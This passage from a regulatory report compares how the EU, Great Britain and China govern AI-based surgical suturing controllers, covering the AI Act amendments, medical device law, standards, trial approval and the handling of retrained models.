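The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Under its preamble, functions that serve only automation, convenience or user assistance are not safety functions. The suturing controller is still a safety component, even though it automates a task that a surgeon can do, because the definition also covers any component whose failure endangers health, as a misdirected needle would.

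For a high-risk system, four of the AI Act's requirements matter most here:

- **Data governance.** The training and test data must be relevant to the intended use and sufficiently representative of it. If all the recordings came from two hospitals with the same camera, the makers would have to show that the controller also works elsewhere, or limit its use. Under strict safeguards, they may process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to look for bias if no other data would do.
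- **Logging.** The system must automatically record events that help to trace a fault. For the controller, these would include the planned and actual position of each stitch, every takeover and the software version. Makers and hospitals have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That is too short for a join that narrows after a year, so the makers should keep them longer.
- **Human oversight.** The supervisor must be able to understand the system's limits, resist the tendency to rely on it too much, and bring it to a halt in a safe state. A pedal that freezes the arm with the needle in moving bowel would not meet the last condition.
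- **Accuracy.** The maker must state the system's accuracy in the instructions and keep its performance consistent. "Accurate suturing" is not enough. A useful statement would give the share of stitches within 2 millimetres of the mark on moving bowel, and the conditions in which that share falls.

One notified body can check these points together with the device requirements, and the maker can include them in its existing risk and quality systems. The requirements apply when the product goes on sale, so they do not replace the permission needed for a trial. The 2026 amendment also extended the AI Act's provisions on testing in real-world conditions to AI in regulated products, but it did not affect other laws on such testing, so the six-patient study would still need authorisation under the MDR.

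University researchers have more freedom. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps the exemption for AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A company that intends to sell its controller could hardly rely on that exemption.

### The dates now in force

The high-risk rules were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. The EU delayed them until August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The law firm CMS lists medical devices among the products covered by the delay.

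| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment enters into force, and notified bodies for devices may, under certain conditions, assess AI for the next 18 months |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission's guidelines on combining the AI requirements with existing risk and quality systems |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which AI requirements it will limit because product laws already give equal protection |
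| 27 January 2028 | The 18-month period for notified bodies ends |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules start to apply to AI in medical devices |

The temporary power of the notified bodies ends six months before the rules apply. A maker should ask its notified body whether it has applied for designation under the AI Act. The body can apply during those 18 months or afterwards, but if it doesn't, the maker may have to find another one just as demand peaks.

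If a manufacturer lawfully sells at least one unit of a product before 2 August 2028, it can go on selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. A significant change to the design ends this exemption. If retraining the AI model after that date counts as a significant change, manufacturers have a reason not to retrain a mediocre one.

Under the AI Act, a later change that the maker planned for in the original assessment is not a "substantial modification" and does not require a new assessment under the Act. Makers could therefore describe their retraining procedure and pass marks in the first technical file. The notified body may still have to approve the new version under the device rules.

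Under the MDR's own transition period, makers of devices certified under the older rules have until 2027 or 2028 to comply, depending on the risk class. This might cover the teleoperated robot in the example, but not the controller, because adding it would be a significant change and devices that change significantly lose their transitional status.

### The proposed reform of the device rules

On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying the MDR. The title of its *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2025) shows that it would also change the AI Act's list of product laws, which is the most important part for surgical robots. The AI Act's high-risk rules apply directly to products in Section A of the list, which includes medical devices. They mostly don't apply directly to products in Section B, whose own laws are supposed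 to include similar requirements eventually. The July amendment moved machinery to Section B, and the Commission's proposal would do the same for medical devices.

Other changes would affect the suturing controller less directly. Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* lists looser classification for certain devices, an end to fixed five-year recertification, special pathways for breakthrough devices and more predictable timelines at notified bodies. The makers of a supervised suturing controller might apply for a breakthrough pathway, but they would first need evidence that the controller offers patients something hand suturing does not.

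EU governments broadly support the plan. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a June progress report, records general support for the breakthrough pathway. Several governments also favour a single set of rules for medical devices with AI, although some want to add to the Commission's proposed powers to set AI requirements for devices. Several worry about the combined effect of so many simplifications.

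The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. The committee's version largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The present rules still apply, because the Parliament aims to adopt its position in early 2027 and must then agree on a final text with the governments.

The TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection organisations, warned on the day of the vote that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but the concern is reasonable for learned controllers. If medical devices left Section A before the device rules covered training data and logs, EU product law would have no explicit requirements for either in these devices. The July amendment obliges the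 Commission to write equivalent AI requirements for machinery that apply by August 2028. A similar duty and deadline for medical devices would address most of this concern.

A company planning to certify a controller in 2028 should prepare the data and logging evidence anyway. It needs most of this evidence to find faults in the controller, and a notified body may ask for it under the device rules.

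### The standards that assessors use

Laws such as the MDR set out what a device must achieve, and technical standards describe accepted ways to achieve it. Following the standards is voluntary, but a manufacturer that uses its own method must convince the assessor that it is as good.

| Standard | Subject | What it asks of a learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 80601-2-77 | Safety and essential performance of robotic surgical equipment | Keep the instruments under control in the patient, even when a part fails |
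| IEC TR 60601-4-1 | Medical equipment with a degree of autonomy | State which functions the controller takes over and how the supervisor stays informed |
| ISO 14971 | Risk management | List the harm each wrong movement could do, reduce the risk, and check the estimates after sale |
| IEC 62304 | The life cycle of medical software | Plan, test and document every version as software whose failure could kill |
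| ISO 14155 | Clinical investigations of devices | Justify the trial with earlier tests, follow a fixed protocol, and record every device fault, even a harmless one |

The second document is a technical report, so it offers guidance and a maker cannot be certified against it. Its four functions, described at the start, still help a maker decide what to test. If the controller executes the stitch and the surgeon monitors it, the maker needs evidence about both.

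IEC 62304, the software standard, fits learned models least well. For the most dangerous class of software, it requires engineers to divide the program into units and to design and verify each one. They can do this for the code that reads the camera or limits the needle's speed, but not for a trained network, because none of its millions of numerical weights corresponds to a requirement such as "do not pierce the opposite wall". The maker can document how it trained the network, but has to show that the network is safe mainly by testing the whole controller and placing conventional, fully verified limits around it.

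Risk management is easier to adapt. BS/AAMI 34971, a companion to ISO 14971 from British and American standards bodies, covers machine learning hazards such as biased data and excessive trust in the system. The suturing team could use it to add entries that an ordinary robot's risk file would lack, such as "the tracking model mistakes a fold for the cut edge".

### United Kingdom: trials, the AI Airlock and NICE

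In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees devices under rules based on the EU's older directives. The sponsor of a first trial notifies the MHRA and can start if the agency does not object within 60 days and an ethics committee approves. To change the device during the trial, the sponsor needs another letter of no objection. To sell the device, the maker needs either a UKCA mark, which involves a British approved body (the equivalent of an EU notified body), or a CE mark, which Great Britain still accepts. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

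In 2024 the MHRA launched the AI Airlock, a sandbox in which developers work with regulators and the National Health Service (NHS) on questions that existing rules do not cover well. Taking part does not authorise a product for sale. The pilot covered only software, including a tool that drafts part of a radiology report, and there is no record of a surgical robot going through it. The Society of Robotic Surgery's July agenda lists the Airlock among the sandboxes that robot makers might join.

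The suturing team could bring the Airlock a question about supervision, such as how many unannounced takeovers a surgeon should complete on the bench before supervising a patient's operation. Asking whether the controller is accurate would be less useful, since ordinary tests can answer that.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on whether devices that are legal to sell are also worth buying. It uses early value assessments for promising technologies with incomplete evidence. In April 2025, it recommended 11 surgical robots, five for soft tissue and six for bones and joints, for use in the NHS while hospitals and companies collect more evidence over three years.

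One of the five was Versius, a teleoperated robot from CMR Surgical in Cambridge. Surgeons first used it on patients in India, and it received its CE mark in 2019. In 2025, NICE still considered the evidence too limited for an unconditional recommendation, although Versius had long since reached level 9, the top of the readiness scale, which represents routine sale.

NICE's recommendation would not cover a suturing controller added to one of these robots. The NHS would want to know whether the controller saves operating time or prevents leaks, and whether either benefit justifies its price. A maker could propose adding the number of takeovers and the leak rate to the data collection already under way, so that results with and without the controller can be compared.

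### China: testing before the trial

The National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) puts surgical robots in class III, the highest of its three classes. Before a trial, the sponsor has to finalise the design and obtain a report of tests against the device's technical requirements. The Chinese readiness standard includes this type testing at level 8. Testers can check the arms against YY 9706.277, China's version of IEC 80601-2-77. The makers would have to write their own measurable requirements for the controller, such as the largest permitted distance between a stitch and its mark.

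The NMPA must approve a trial in advance only if the device is on a list of especially risky types. The list published in 2020 contains implants such as heart valves but no surgical robots. The sponsor of the suturing controller would need ethics approval and would file the trial with the provincial authority. This is a lighter check than the American or European one, although the early test report partly makes up for it. The rule about a final design also leaves less room for early studies in which engineers adjust a device between patients.

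The clinical evaluation can rely on a comparison with a similar device or on a trial. No supervised suturing controller is on sale, so a maker would almost certainly need a trial. It could submit results from Europe or the United States, but would have to show that they apply to Chinese patients and hospitals. The NMPA's review centre has 90 working days to assess a class III application, not counting the time the maker takes to answer questions. Inspectors also check the maker's quality system. A registration lasts five years.

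Innovative devices can take a faster route to approval in China. The maker must own a Chinese patent on the core technology, have a largely finished product, and show that it is the first of its kind in China and offers a clear clinical benefit. The NMPA then assigns a contact person, gives early advice, and gives the device priority in testing and review, but does not lower the standard of evidence.

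MicroPort MedBot's teleoperated robot, Toumai, took this route. The NMPA registered it in January 2022 for urological operations and extended the registration to general, chest and gynaecological surgery in 2023. Toumai needed the extension even though its arms were the same. Makers of suturing robots should expect to need one too if they begin with healthy small bowel and later want to include Crohn's disease. In July 2025, the NMPA announced ten measures to support advanced devices, including medical robots and AI.

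China has the most specific rule for retrained models. Guidance from the NMPA's review centre distinguishes changes to the algorithm from updates that only add training data. After a data-only update, the maker compares the new version's performance with that of the last registered version. The maker must apply to change the registration if the difference is statistically significant, but can otherwise handle the update within its own quality system. Because the comparison is always with the registered version, a maker can't let performance drift through a series of small updates.

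The rule works well for software that reads scans, because testers can run both versions on the same thousands of images. It works less well for suturing, because each piece of fresh bowel can be used only once and tests are small. In a hypothetical test, the registered version completes 26 of 30 joins without help and the retrained version completes 20. Failures rise from four to ten, but the difference is not statistically significant, so the update could count as minor. Makers should therefore set a limit on how much worse the new version may be, and test enough joins to rule out a larger decline.

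### The three systems compared

The table applies to the suturing controller and assumes that it stays in class IIb in Europe.

| | European Union | Great Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before first use in people | Authorisation from each country's authority and no negative ethics opinion | No objection from the MHRA within 60 days, and ethics approval | Final design, passed product test, ethics approval and filing with the provincial authority |
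| Before sale | Clinical evaluation, notified body's certificate and CE mark; AI Act requirements from 2 August 2028 | UKCA mark through an approved body, or a CE mark; NICE's advice affects purchase, not legality | Product test, clinical evaluation, quality inspection and NMPA registration |
| Model retrained during a trial | Notification and a wait of at least 38 days if the change is substantial | New letter of no objection | Probably a new product test and ethics review, since the design should be final |
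| Model retrained after sale | Notified body's approval if safety or performance could change; may end the AI Act's grace period | Approved body's approval for a significant change | Change of registration if the algorithm changes significantly or performance differs significantly from the registered version |
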